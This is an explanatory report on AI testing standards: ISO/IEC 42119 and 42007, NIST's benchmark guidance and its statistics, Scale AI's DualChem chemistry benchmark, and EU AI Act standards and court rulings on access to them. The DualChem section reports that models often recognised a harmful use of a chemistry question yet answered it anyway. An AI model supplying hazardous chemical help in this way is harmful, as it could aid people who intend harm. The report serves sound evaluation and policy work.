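MLCommons, which runs the performance benchmark MLPerf and the safety benchmark AILuminate, reports that parts 2 and 3 of the 42119 series cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing methods. The title of its announcement, "MLCommons Benchmarks Are Now in ISO Standards", is accurate but could lead readers to think that ISO requires the benchmarks or has approved them.

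A standard could contain either of these two sentences:

- "The tester shall run benchmark X and report the score."
- "The tester shall use a documented benchmark, for example X."

The first makes X compulsory for anyone who claims to follow the standard. Under the second, testers can use X, a rival's benchmark or a new one, as long as they document it. ISO and IEC keep a separate list, called "normative references", for outside documents whose content becomes a requirement. They also warn in their documents that a trade name "does not constitute an endorsement". The bibliography of TR 42106 also includes Llama Guard, a model from Meta that flags harmful text, and NIST's 2002 face recognition test, but testers don't have to use either.

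If a standard required a privately owned benchmark, the owner could decide who was able to comply by choosing who got a licence or access to hidden questions. When a standard cites the benchmark only as an example, a tester who can't get access can use another. The citation doesn't give anyone a right to see the hidden questions.

Being an example is still valuable, because a laboratory that has to pick a benchmark and defend its choice to a client will probably find it easiest to pick one that an ISO document names. MLCommons argues that citing open benchmarks saves small companies from paying licence fees for proprietary ones, though that benefit depends on how open the benchmark is.

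### From a standard to a certificate

Certification requires a conformity assessment scheme, a set of rules on what to assess, which requirements it must meet and how to check them. SC 42 is writing ISO/IEC 42007, which gives guidance to people who design such schemes for AI systems. Companies can already get certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, but these cover how an organisation manages AI rather than the AI system itself.

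A scheme that used part 8 might work like this:

1. A scheme owner, such as a regulator, a trade association or a certification company, decides to certify the safety of customer-service chatbots.
2. The owner turns "safety" into a requirement that a laboratory can check, such as a violation rate below 1% on a set of 5,000 prompts.
3. A laboratory tests a chatbot by the procedure in part 8 and documents the results.
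4. A certifier reviews the evidence, issues a certificate and decides when an update to the chatbot calls for a new test.

The scheme owner chooses the 1% pass mark, which appears only in the second step. National standards bodies would vote on part 8 but not on the pass mark, and the owner could keep the prompts secret.

ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early draft of 42007, lists 25 properties that a scheme might cover, including safety, truthfulness and fairness. The draft says that each scheme is expected to cover only a few of them, and that properties nobody can describe in a measurable and assessable way are expected to be dropped. This could exclude some kinds of safety.

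The drafters disagreed about how much a certificate should rely on ISO/IEC 42001. Some wanted to certify the organisation and its product together. Others objected that an organisation sets its own objectives under 42001 and might set them lower than other people would accept.

ISO/IEC (2026) issued the enquiry draft of 42007 in August, with comments due by 3 November. *International Standards on AI*, from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), encouraged governments to comment through their national standards bodies. OIML deals with measuring instruments that the law regulates, such as electricity meters, and some of these now contain AI.

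The British Standards Institution (BSI) launched AI assurance schemes in October 2026 without waiting for either document. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that they cover high-risk biometric systems, the performance of large language models and the management of product risks. In *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, BSI offers to use "defined, measurable criteria" to test a model that a client has adapted. It does not list the criteria there, so a buyer who hears that a chatbot did well cannot tell from this description what the chatbot had to do.

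NIST gives every company's face recognition software the same test and publishes all the results, whereas BSI offers to verify a client's own claims about performance, bias and robustness, according to its list of services, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* reports that BSI did this for the face recognition company Corsight, testing its software on controlled datasets and degraded data and checking it for bias. Such a review can expose a false claim, but it may not help a buyer compare two products whose makers made different claims.

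BSI has warned of a possible "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors. It recommends ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006 can make auditors more consistent, but it covers audits of management systems, so it does not set the score a chatbot must reach in a performance test.

### Speed and participation

Consensus has advantages for safety testing. A company can change its own benchmark whenever it likes, but it cannot change an ISO document alone. National bodies that object to a draft get an answer, and buyers in different countries can cite the same document in their contracts. Choy Sauw Kook, Director-General at Enterprise Singapore, argued at the April meeting that early standards also give start-ups the confidence to innovate.

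The process is slow, however. In January 2022 ISO/IEC had a proposal for testing AI systems under another number, with almost the same scope as a later draft of part 2. If this was the same project, part 2 took nearly four years, and ChatGPT came out in the first year. Trick prompts written at the start would have been nearly useless by the end, although the formula for recall had not changed. ISO/IEC (2024) proposed 42007 with a schedule of about three years, from June 2024 to July 2027. The project has kept close to that schedule, so much of the time comes from the process itself rather than from unexpected delays. Ng Cher Pong, the head of Singapore's media and technology regulator, said that standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace".

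Critics also object that well-funded members dominate. Enterprise Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts at the April meeting. Those totals do not show how many of the experts work for AI companies or who wrote the drafts.

The form for 42007 names ANSI, the US member of ISO, as the proposer. ANSI also runs SC 42's secretariat. The contact for the proposal had a Microsoft email address, and the proposed project leader had one at DAkkS, the German body that accredits certification companies. At least in this case, people from organisations with a direct interest in AI certification helped to start the work. This does not show that they control the result, since national bodies still had to approve the project and the early draft records open disagreement.

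Part 8 raises a similar concern because MLCommons is helping to write this document on what makes a good benchmark while running benchmarks of its own. MLCommons has relevant experience, but it would also benefit if the document described MLCommons's methods as good practice. It repeats the saying that "standards are made by those in the room" and is open about the value of taking part.

People outside the working group have some influence. BSI, for example, put the proposal for part 8 online and invited comments. But commenting on a finished text is easier than changing its basic approach, and joining the working group means years of meetings, which an employer usually has to pay for. Officials at the April meeting called for more participation from emerging economies. Singapore and ANSI held a training workshop there for Southeast Asian countries, and ISO held another for standards bodies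 and policymakers from 15 countries. Training helps newcomers understand the process, but they still need someone to fund their time.

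## NIST guidance on evaluating language models, and a benchmark built with a company

By the time outsiders see a draft standard, a small group of experts has usually made the main choices. NIST is trying to involve more people earlier. It publishes research on how to test language models, writes voluntary guidance, and drafts texts that a standards body can take up. Most of this work covers how to run and report a test, but not which questions to ask or what score counts as safe. NIST has also worked with a company, Scale AI, to build a set of test questions on chemistry knowledge that people could use for good or harm. Scale AI keeps the questions secret.

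Much of the work comes from a NIST centre that began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the latest name change as recent. NIST has also begun to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI". NIST (2026) used the new term in November for a draft report on attacks against AI systems, part of a new series numbered SP 2400.

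### How a zero draft becomes a proposed standard

A testing practice can pass through three kinds of NIST document. One example is the number of times a tester asks a model each question. NIST's researchers have worked out how much repeated answers improve the precision of a score. In its draft guidance, NIST tells evaluators to treat the number of repeats as a setting they must choose. A formal standard could one day require evaluators to report that number, but only a standards body can adopt such a standard.

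The zero drafts project, which NIST announced in March 2025, is its way of handing a text to such a body. NIST describes these steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which to take first, how broad each should be, and what existing work to build on.
2. For each topic it selects, NIST publishes a concept paper with a proposed direction.
3. After comments on that paper, NIST writes a first draft of the standard.
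4. NIST revises the draft through further rounds of comment.
5. NIST submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

NIST plans to submit its draft on AI testing through INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the project and SC 42 accepts it, the usual ISO/IEC votes follow. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) says that the agency will then have "no greater influence" over the text than a typical contributor, but NIST still has the advantage of writing the first version.

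By the end of July 2026, neither of the pilot's two drafts had reached the last step. The documentation draft lists what developers should or could include when they publish information about a model or dataset. NIST released the first full version in July and took comments until 16 September for a revision that might be the final one. The testing draft was still an outline, although NIST had asked for comments on it by September 2025.

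Even a finished testing draft would be unlikely to contain a safety metric. NIST plans to define the main terms and help organisations choose methods that suit their aims. It plans to leave the methods themselves to an appendix because it thinks the field is changing too fast to settle them. Of the four topics on its original list, only reducing the risks of synthetic content, for example with watermarks, had a proposed scope that mentioned metrics. NIST did not select that topic for the pilot.

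The definitions could still be useful. To validate a system in NIST's sense, an evaluator has to know who will use it and for what. A laboratory that knows nothing about the hospital that wants to buy a chatbot could confirm that the chatbot correctly answers 90% of a set of medical questions, but it could not tell the hospital whether 90% is good enough.

### What NIST AI 800-2 asks of evaluators

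CAISI released its most detailed guidance on benchmarks as a draft on 30 January 2026. NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers tests that software runs and grades, often using another language model as the grader. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at companies that develop or use AI and at outside evaluators, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

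In the first part, NIST asks evaluators to decide what they want to find out and choose benchmarks that can measure it. A buyer comparing two chatbots may want their average scores, while someone assessing a serious risk may care more about a model's worst behaviour. Evaluators should also consider whether a model was trained on the benchmark questions.

The second part covers the test procedure. NIST gives four aims: to make results comparable, reflect real use, control costs and get good performance from the model. These aims can conflict. Using one prompt for every model makes comparison simple, but a model that handles it badly may seem less capable than it is. NIST therefore wants evaluators to document their settings. It also wants them to track results and look for bugs in the test itself.

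The third part is about analysis and reporting. Evaluators should estimate the uncertainty in their scores, share details of the test and make only claims the results support. NIST suggests they consider publishing the result for each question along with the overall score. It also lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did and wrote, as an emerging practice.

This third part would help outsiders most. They could recompute the score from the results for each question and check the transcripts for grading mistakes. But nobody has to publish either, and a transcript from a hidden test would usually reveal the question.

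The comment period closed on 31 March 2026. No final version seems to have been published by July, because guidance from an international network of government institutes still cited the draft that month.

### Criticisms of the draft

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praises the draft's structure but criticises its focus on accuracy. Accuracy does not measure whether an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using tools) fails on the same tasks each time. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks might always fail on the same 30%, in which case its users can learn not to give it those tasks, or it might fail on different tasks each time, in which case they won't know when to check its work.

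The researchers proposed measuring four further qualities:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with rewording, changed data formats and technical faults.
- **Predictability:** whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks set rules, and how much harm that does.

They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers called these findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks. They were also recommending their own framework to NIST, but their basic point about the two kinds of 70% does not depend on that framework, and any evaluator can check it by running a test several times.

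The researchers also found errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. Because of these errors, an agent that solved a task and was rightly confident could be marked down for overconfidence. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's predictability score improved. They could find the errors because they had access to the tasks and answers, which outsiders do not have for a hidden benchmark.

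The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights group, and 17 other organisations objected that NIST's draft doesn't recommend tests for discrimination in areas such as housing, lending and employment. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on the group's own test of whether language models steer homebuyers by race. NFHA concluded that the most important decisions come in the first part of the guidance, when evaluators choose what to measure, because even a careful test can miss the harm if it measures the wrong thing.

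NFHA used another model to grade the answers, and found that the test could stop working if the provider withdrew that model. This can prevent independent validation even when the questions are public, because a replacement grader may be stricter or more lenient. An outsider who gets a different score two years later cannot easily tell whether the difference comes from the tested model or the grader. NFHA asked NIST to recommend a plan for replacing graders. NFHA staff also read the raw answers and found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

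Some readers will use benchmark scores for purposes other than choosing a model. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) lists certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to address these uses. If an insurer bases a price on a score, the developer has more reason to get a good one, and the insurer has more reason to want someone other than the developer to check it.

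### The statistics of NIST AI 800-3

A benchmark score can be used to estimate either how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark or how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy, and show that the two can have very different margins of error.

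Suppose a model answers 200 questions five times each and gets 700 of the 1,000 answers right, a score of 70%. The standard error measures how far such a score would typically vary by chance. If the model has the same 70% chance on every question, all 1,000 answers are independent, and the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.014, or about 1.4 percentage points.

Now suppose the model always gets 140 questions right and always gets the other 60 wrong. The repeats add no information, so the tester has in effect only 200 answers from which to estimate generalized accuracy. The standard error is

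√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or about 3.2 points.

Benchmark accuracy, by contrast, has no uncertainty in this second case, because another run of the same 200 questions would give 70% again.

Most models fall somewhere between these extremes. With *n* questions and *k* runs of each, the standard error of generalized accuracy is

√(*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)),

where *B* is the variance between questions (how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another) and *W* is the average variance within a question (how much its answers to the same question vary). For benchmark accuracy, only the second term counts.

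For example, a model might always get 100 questions right, get 80 right half the time, and always get 20 wrong. Its expected score is again 70%, with *B* = 0.11 and *W* = 0.10. The standard error is 1.0 point for benchmark accuracy and about 2.5 points for generalized accuracy. For a score of 70%, the 95% confidence interval is therefore 68% to 72% on these questions and 65% to 75% on questions like them.

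Running the same questions more often does little to narrow the wider range. Increasing the runs per question from five to 50 reduces the standard error of generalized accuracy only from 2.5 to 2.4 points. Using 400 questions with five runs each reduces it to 1.8. An outsider who wants a more precise estimate therefore needs more questions, which may be available only from the benchmark's owner.

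Keller and colleagues also tried a method called a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version, a model's chance *p* of a right answer follows

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question.

The method treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a wider population. It often gives narrower margins of error than a simple average, but only if its assumptions roughly fit the data.

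The researchers applied it to 22 models on three public benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how difficult the questions were for the models. A group of models averaged about 83% on two other tasks, a logic test and a set of word problems about tables. They answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions, but some table questions were much harder for them than others. NIST also notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. A developer could therefore correctly report a higher score than a rival's without showing that its model is better in general.

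An outsider needs the result of every run on every question to calculate these margins, because the headline score of 70% could have a standard error of 1.4 or 3.2 points. The formulas also cannot correct a wrong answer key or a biased choice of questions. If experts pick the questions by hand, someone still has to argue that those questions represent the wider group.

### Guidance for real use, uplift and outside evaluators

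NIST's next draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026), goes beyond benchmarks to AI systems in use. It presents a method for organisations to build their own assessments. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the four stages are to articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. A hospital that wants software to write medical notes might first state what the notes must contain, then choose tests, run them, and decide whether the results answer its original question. NIST published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October.

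The framework adds flexibility, but results may not be comparable, because two hospitals could both follow it correctly and choose different tests. Corporate Compliance Insights warns companies not to treat the evaluation as a test that an AI system can pass. It argues that it matters more whether the evaluation could give the organisation the information it needed.

In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft, SP 2400-801, for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. The draft extends NIST's guidance to studies of people, which automated benchmarks cannot replace. A model may be able to list the correct steps of a dangerous procedure but explain them too badly for a beginner to follow. An uplift study can detect this by giving two similar groups the same task, one with the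 model and one without. The result depends heavily on what the group without the model may use. If that group cannot search the web, the study may attribute to the model help that people could easily have found elsewhere.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. In July the network still cited the draft of NIST's AI 800-2. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft but is aimed at outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks.

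Its main addition is advice on capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. For example, an evaluator might rewrite prompts that a model misunderstands or refuses. The evaluator should record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. The network allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find the most each can do, but wants the same grading for all of them. It also tells evaluators to compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample of answers. This would catch many of the grading errors that can distort a violation rate.

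However, the network's guidance largely excludes violation rates. It leaves out tests of a model's safeguards, including what the model refuses, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. NIST also focused AI 800-2 on what models can do, although it noted that many of the practices apply to other kinds of behaviour. An outsider can use both documents to run a better test, but neither provides an agreed measure of whether a chatbot is safe.

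### DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from Scale AI

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluation services, released DualChem in October 2026. It was the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale had signed with NIST's centre in February 2025. DualChem has 600 questions on laboratory chemistry, such as how to design, make or purify a molecule. The answers could help a student with an experiment or someone who wants to make something harmful.

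According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), chemists wrote the questions and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. Specialists from CAISSI and other parts of the US government advised on the scope and question categories. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject.

Scale tested more than 30 models. On average they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% without a model's help and about 48% with it, an uplift of 16 percentage points. With help, they did about as well as the average model alone. They may have added little knowledge of their own or had trouble telling good advice from bad.

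The models often identified a possible harmful use of a question but usually answered it anyway. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected them to refuse more often when they assessed the risk as high and the benefit as small, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of how serious the risk was agreed only weakly with those of experts.

DualChem's results are harder to interpret than a violation rate because they are closer to a measure of potential harm than of actual misbehaviour. A high score shows that a model gives correct chemical advice, which helps honest chemists but could also help people who intend harm. Answering a question is not always a failure, because the questions are ambiguous by design and a model that refused them all would be useless to a laboratory.

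The scores also have margins of error. A score of 67% on 600 questions would have a standard error of about 1.9 points if the model answered each question once and the questions were a random sample of similar questions. Sehwag's announcement does not include the number of human participants, which readers would need to judge how precise the 16-point uplift is.

### Ownership and secrecy under a CRADA

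Scale and NIST worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act lets federal laboratories make such agreements with companies, universities and others. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it cannot give its partner money. Different rules cover the inventions, texts and secrets that come out of the work:

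| What the project produces or uses | Position under US law |
|---|---|
| An invention by the company's staff alone | The company can keep ownership, and normally gives the government a free licence for its own purposes |
| An invention by the laboratory's staff, alone or with the company | The company can choose an exclusive licence for an agreed field, and the government keeps the right to use the invention |
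| Text that federal employees write as part of their jobs | Nobody has copyright in it in the United States |
| Text that the company's staff write | The company normally has the copyright |
| Trade secrets that the company supplies | The laboratory must not disclose them |
| New findings that would be trade secrets if the company had supplied them | The laboratory can keep them secret for up to five years |

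The rules on inventions matter little for DualChem, because its value lies in the questions and answers. If Scale's chemists wrote them, Scale probably owns the copyright and can treat them as a trade secret. The five-year limit covers new findings from the research, not secrets the company brings to it, so the ban on disclosing the questions would last as long as they remained a trade secret.

A member of the public could ask NIST for the questions under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. The request would probably fail, because the Act exempts trade secrets and the law on CRADAs forbids disclosing them. The categories that government specialists helped to design may be easier to obtain, although NIST may still have grounds to withhold them.

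The government's automatic licence covers inventions but not a set of questions, so the terms of the agreement determine whether CAISSI has its own copy of DualChem and whether it can run the test without Scale. Sehwag's announcement does not give those terms.

### Who should hold the questions

Fenkell said that Scale wanted questions no model had seen before, so that governments could trust the results. This is the usual reason for keeping a test set hidden. This test set also calls for caution because a collection of correct answers to hazardous chemistry questions could help someone do harm.

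These reasons justify hiding the questions from developers and the public, but they do not explain why a company should hold them. Scale works for the industry that the benchmark measures, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025, four months after the agreement with NIST. Scale may therefore have a financial interest in how some models score. There is no evidence that it has favoured anyone, but outsiders have no direct way to check. In face recognition tests, by contrast, NIST holds the photographs and runs the software itself, and it has no product to sell.

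Scale has expertise and capacity that the government wanted, and a public agency working alone might have taken longer or built a worse test. Fenkell also said that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. But officials who rely on a score they cannot reproduce are little better able to check it than the public is.

Outsiders can check whether other tests rank the models in an order similar to the published scores. They can also write their own questions in the same categories, though this takes skilled chemists and would not show whether Scale's scores are right. Without the original questions, they cannot recompute the 67% or check the answer key for errors like those in τ-bench.

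The finding about refusals is easier to check. A university could write its own ambiguous chemistry questions, ask models to rate the risk of each, and see whether the models refuse the ones they rate riskiest. If they usually answer those too, the result would support Scale's finding even though the questions differ.

Fenkell hopes that DualChem will be a "blueprint" and says Scale could build similar tests in any field the government cares about. If CAISSI accepts, it could ask for a sealed copy of the questions, the right to run them itself, and permission for independent chemists to inspect the answers in confidence. The government could then check the scores itself instead of relying on the company, and developers would still not see the test.

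## Standards under the European AI Act and the right to read them

European standards are voluntary, like NIST's guidance, but some carry legal weight. If an AI system follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission has approved for the purpose, the authorities presume that the system meets the part of the EU's AI Act that the standard covers. Readers have usually had to buy harmonised standards, and since 2018 campaigners have argued that anyone should be able to read them for free.

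Most of the standards requested for the AI Act concern high-risk systems. These systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, and AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product such as a toy.

### How a European standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU legislators have often written broad requirements into law and left the technical details to standards bodies. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI it works like this:

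1. The Commission sends a formal request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national bodies of 34 European countries.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standard. Commission officials attend its meetings and comment on drafts, but do not write them.
3. The national members comment and vote on the draft in an enquiry, much as they do at ISO.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
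5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The citation gives the number and title but not the text.

The last step, citation in the Official Journal, gives the standard its legal effect. In July 2026, CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard for the AI Act, on quality management. Following it gave companies no legal advantage until 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision to cite it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

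The advantage, called a presumption of conformity, comes from Article 40 of the Act and extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. EN 18286 covers Article 17, which requires providers (the companies that put AI systems on the market) to have procedures for designing, testing and monitoring them. A provider that follows EN 18286 therefore gets no presumption that its system is accurate. Authorities can still investigate a system that follows a standard, and a provider can prove compliance without following one.

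Providers of high-risk biometric systems, such as some face recognition systems, can assess their own systems if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must have them checked by a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a member state.

Outsiders know little about how JTC 21 makes its choices. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' employers and the committee's minutes. The Commission replied that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry quotes the Commission as saying that it could not share the minutes widely "for both personal data protection and copyright reasons". Copyright can therefore keep outsiders from reading the committee's reasons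 for choosing a measure, as well as the standard itself.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, partly because the Commission reviews the content of each standard before approving it. She also encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open.

### What Article 15 requires

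Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Robustness means withstanding errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

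The article requires the Commission to work with organisations such as measurement institutes and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It does not specify a formula or pass mark, name a benchmark, or set a date for one.

Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications into "suitable" and "unsuitable". In a test on 1,000 applications that recruiters have already sorted, the software agrees with the recruiters on 920, so the company declares an accuracy of 92%. When a tester puts the same applications into a different page layout, agreement falls to 84%. Article 15 does not settle whether 92% is high enough for hiring or whether a fall of eight percentage points is acceptable. The recruiters may also have been biased, in which case high agreement would suggest that the software shares their bias.

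The Commission's 2023 request asked for standards that would help providers fill these gaps, including, where justified, metrics and levels for particular kinds of system. JTC 21 first put accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2 ("pr" marks a draft). *AI trustworthiness framework*, from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), describes the draft's scope as "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning requirements for every sector, with a method for adapting them to a particular use.

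This scope suggests that the company selling the hiring software would choose its own metric and threshold. If the final standard worked that way, the company could gain a presumption of conformity by meeting a threshold it had set itself. The Commission's review might prevent this, because it is meant to check whether each standard offers "a guaranteed level of protection". A standard that accepted any well-documented threshold would have trouble passing that test, but no single threshold would suit every kind of system.

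JTC 21 has since split the work. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July list of projects from Luxembourg's standards authorities, gives part 2 of the series as transparency and includes no part on accuracy or robustness. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, JTC 21 started part 4, on accuracy, and part 5, on robustness, on 4 August. The abstract of part 4 in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for all sectors, but no particular metric.

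Formulas may appear in more specialised documents instead. The Luxembourg list includes prEN 18281, a European draft on evaluating computer vision systems, and ISO/IEC 23282, the project on language systems that SC 42 also plans to use for testing chatbots.

### Late standards and later deadlines

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission issued a new request in June 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025, while slides from the Council of the European Union give August 2026. Most of the standards were not ready by either date.

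CEN and CENELEC (2025) responded in October 2025 with what they called an "exceptional and temporary measure". If the national members approve a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without a final vote and deal with any comments in the next version. This saves months, but a valid criticism of a metric might not lead to a change until after companies have started using the standard. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, reports that the Commission has also agreed to check the requested drafts before the enquiry. This may catch legal problems earlier.

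The EU then postponed the legal requirements for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system. The Official Journal's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

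The rules for uses such as hiring and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. In December 2026, therefore, no provider yet has to comply with Article 15. The main standards had reached these stages:

| Document | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
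| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project started August 2026, no draft listed |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project started August 2026, no draft listed |

The accuracy standard could miss the new deadline as well. EN 18286 entered its enquiry in autumn 2025 and took almost a year to reach the Official Journal. At that pace, the accuracy draft would have to enter its enquiry around the end of 2026 for the Commission to cite it by December 2027. If it is late, providers of hiring software will have no harmonised standard to use in showing that they comply with Article 15. The Commission could also issue "common specifications" under the Act, which give a similar presumption of conformity.

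None of these documents will give a standard violation rate for chatbots. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them. Developers can follow a code of practice instead, but doing so does not create a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

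### Public.Resource.Org v Commission

The main European case on access to standards began with a 2018 request to the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. The request came from Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal documents online, and Right to Know, an Irish group. Three of the standards concerned toy safety. The fourth described how to simulate wear on coated metal objects before testing how much nickel they release, since nickel can cause skin allergies.

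The Commission refused. EU law lets anyone living in the EU request documents that its institutions hold, but the institutions can withhold a document to protect someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing it. The Commission relied on the standards bodies' copyright and saw no such interest, according to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2024). The EU's General Court agreed in 2021, and the two groups appealed.

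On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned both decisions (case C-588/21 P). Its reasoning had three main steps.

The Court first confirmed its 2016 holding in *James Elliott Construction* that harmonised standards are part of EU law. Private bodies draft the standards, but the Commission requests them, supervises the work and decides whether to cite them.

The Court then considered the standards' legal effects. A product that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, so the standard affects people's rights and duties even when companies may choose another method. Companies had less choice with the nickel standard, because the EU's chemicals law required the European test methods.

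Finally, the Court held that people must be able to find out what the law requires, and that they may need to read a standard to check whether a product or service complies. This created an overriding public interest in disclosure, so the Commission had been wrong to refuse it.

The Court did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards. Its Advocate General, who gives the judges an independent opinion, had argued that it should not. In *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024), CEN and CENELEC welcomed the Court's decision not to follow that argument. According to Euronews (2024), the two bodies maintain that copyright may still prevent people from reproducing a standard they obtain this way. The applicants' lawyers predicted a "full reset of the European Standardisation System".

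For a tester, permission to read is worth a lot even without permission to copy, because copyright does not cover the test method itself.

In a second case, a Dutch foundation that tries to stop young people smoking challenged the use of the ISO methods that EU law requires for measuring tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarettes. Critics say these methods underestimate what smokers inhale, because smokers' fingers and lips cover small holes in the filter that stay open in the testing machine. The critics therefore needed to know exactly how the test worked. The Court of Justice ruled in April 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2026) say it repeated that the public needs access to harmonised standards with legal effects, and again did not rule on copyright.

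### ISO and IEC sue the Commission

After the 2024 judgment, the Commission began to release more standards. Some belonged to ISO and IEC, because European bodies often adopt international standards. In December 2024 the two organisations asked the General Court to annul a Commission decision of 27 September granting access to their standards.

The Official Journal's *Case T-631/24* (2025) lists three grounds on which ISO and IEC challenge the Commission's release of the documents. They argue that the Commission should have consulted them first. They also say that it failed to assess whether there was an overriding public interest in disclosing international standards, as opposed to harmonised ones, and whether disclosure would harm the EU's international relations.

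The second argument matters most for AI testing. Companies around the world use ISO and IEC standards, while the presumption of conformity exists only in the EU. ISO and IEC can reasonably argue that a ruling about European toy standards should not govern documents they sell worldwide. The Commission can reply that when a European standard adopts an international text, European readers need that text to know what the standard requires.

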